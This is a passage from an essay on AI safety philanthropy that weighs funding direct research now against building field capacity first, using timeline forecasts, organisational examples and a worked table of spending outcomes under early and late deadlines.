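He was least certain about the last of these, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth, skills and choosing a direction, and leaving more of the specific research until later. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could easily be worth ten times as much as if it were done later.

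Ord was writing when surveys of AI researchers gave median dates of 2040 to 2050. If transformative AI is two or three years away, his reasoning mostly favours direct work, because researchers can now study systems that resemble the dangerous ones and recruits have little time to recruit others. But research that needs five one-year steps in sequence would finish too late even if it started now, so a funder should look for something useful that takes fewer steps.

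Direct work and growth are also harder to separate than Ord's argument suggests. A reader replied to him in 2014 that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about building a movement attracts people who like to talk. Ord accepted that some early research helps a movement grow and gives it academic credibility. A grant for a good experiment today may therefore also add to capacity, even if the funder wants only the result.

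### Paying ahead of need

Coefficient Giving is already funding organisations ahead of need, reasoning that they take time to expand. A group that spends $10 million well this year might grow enough to spend $30 million well next year, and a new donor could then fund the larger budget. If nobody funds the group this year, it may still be able to use only $10 million when that donor arrives.

Coefficient Giving explains its faster giving to global health by saying that smoothing spending over time probably does more good than saving up for a spike. It calls the faster spending a bet, because it can't be sure that future donors will "pick up the baton". The bet is riskier in AI safety because it also depends on when the deadline comes.

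Smaller donors have a related reason to hurry. The essay *we need unhobbled donors* argues that individuals should give before the large donors arrive and should start projects that those donors would overlook. Their money makes a larger difference while funding is scarce, and they don't need a big organisation's approval.

There are three main arguments against paying for capacity early. First, capacity that is ready only after the deadline can't help prevent what happens before it. With two or three years left, newly trained mentors and much of the work of new organisations would come too late, as in the earlier examples.

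Rapid growth can do harm. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse, and Forethought warns that overspending could attract grifters or distort the field. A funder can't easily undo the damage, because people who join for the money may later hire others like themselves.

Third, a later decision can be better informed. A funder who builds a large team for one research agenda in 2026 may learn in 2027 that new models have made the agenda obsolete. This is a good reason to prefer capacity with many uses, such as skilled engineers, research managers or computing power, over a large team built around one idea. It is a weaker reason to wait, because a funder who waits for certainty about the right agenda may have no one to pursue it.

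Coefficient Giving partly hedges between these positions. Most of its AI teams specialise in a subject and plan for a range of timelines, but in 2025 it set up a team, Short Timelines Special Projects, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The team finds and carries out new projects that would be especially helpful in that case, according to *Claire Zabel*, Coefficient's profile of the team's leader. Zabel led Coefficient's capacity-building work from 2018 to 2024, so she should know which kinds of capacity take too long to build.

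Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* recommends weighing each timeline by its probability and by how much the funder's resources could achieve in it. For example, if a short timeline has a 60% chance but a grant would do half as much good in it as in a long one, the short timeline gets a weight of 0.3 and the long one 0.4. Extra work on very short timelines could be especially valuable because fewer people prepare for them and an AI takeover may be more likely in them, but longer timelines give funders time to gather resources and improve their strategy.

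### One choice under two deadlines

Whether to fund work now or build capacity first depends on the deadline. Suppose a funder has plenty of money for two 18-month periods, the first starting in January 2027, but existing groups can turn at most $40 million into useful work in each. If these groups spend half of the first period hiring and training people, they do only half as much useful work in that period, but the field can use $80 million in the second.

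| Plan | Useful work in period 1 | Useful work in period 2 | Total if AI arrives after period 1 | Total if AI arrives after period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for work in both periods | $40m | $40m | $40m | $80m |
| Pay for capacity first | $20m | $80m | $20m | $100m |
| Keep all the money until period 2 | $0 | $40m | $0 | $40m |

Paying for capacity is the best plan if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, but not if it arrives in the middle of 2028. Keeping the money is the worst plan in both cases, however much the investments earn, because the field can't use more than $40 million in the second period.

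If q is the chance of the early deadline, paying for work is worth 80 − 40q on average and paying for capacity is worth 100 − 80q, so capacity is better if q is below 50%. A funder who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and treats the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as the deadline, should pay for work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts see only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and a funder who agrees with them should pay for capacity.

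The break-even point moves if the expansion takes less of existing researchers' time. If hiring and training take only a quarter of the first period, paying for capacity gives $30 million and then $80 million of useful work, and is better when q is below 75%. Recruiting experienced managers from outside the field, or paying an incubator to handle payroll and legal work, could save researchers this time. Computing power and automated research could also loosen staffing limits, and Gan (2026) studies how an AI company should divide its computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

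Delays have the opposite effect. If the new capacity is ready halfway through the second period instead of at its start, the second period produces $60 million of work instead of $80 million. The capacity plan then produces only as much work as the work plan under the late deadline, and still produces less under the early one. Expansion plans often slip by more than nine months.

The calculation also treats a dollar of work as equally valuable under both deadlines. If work is twice as valuable when AI arrives early, because fewer people will have prepared for it, spending on capacity is better only if the chance of an early arrival is below one in three.
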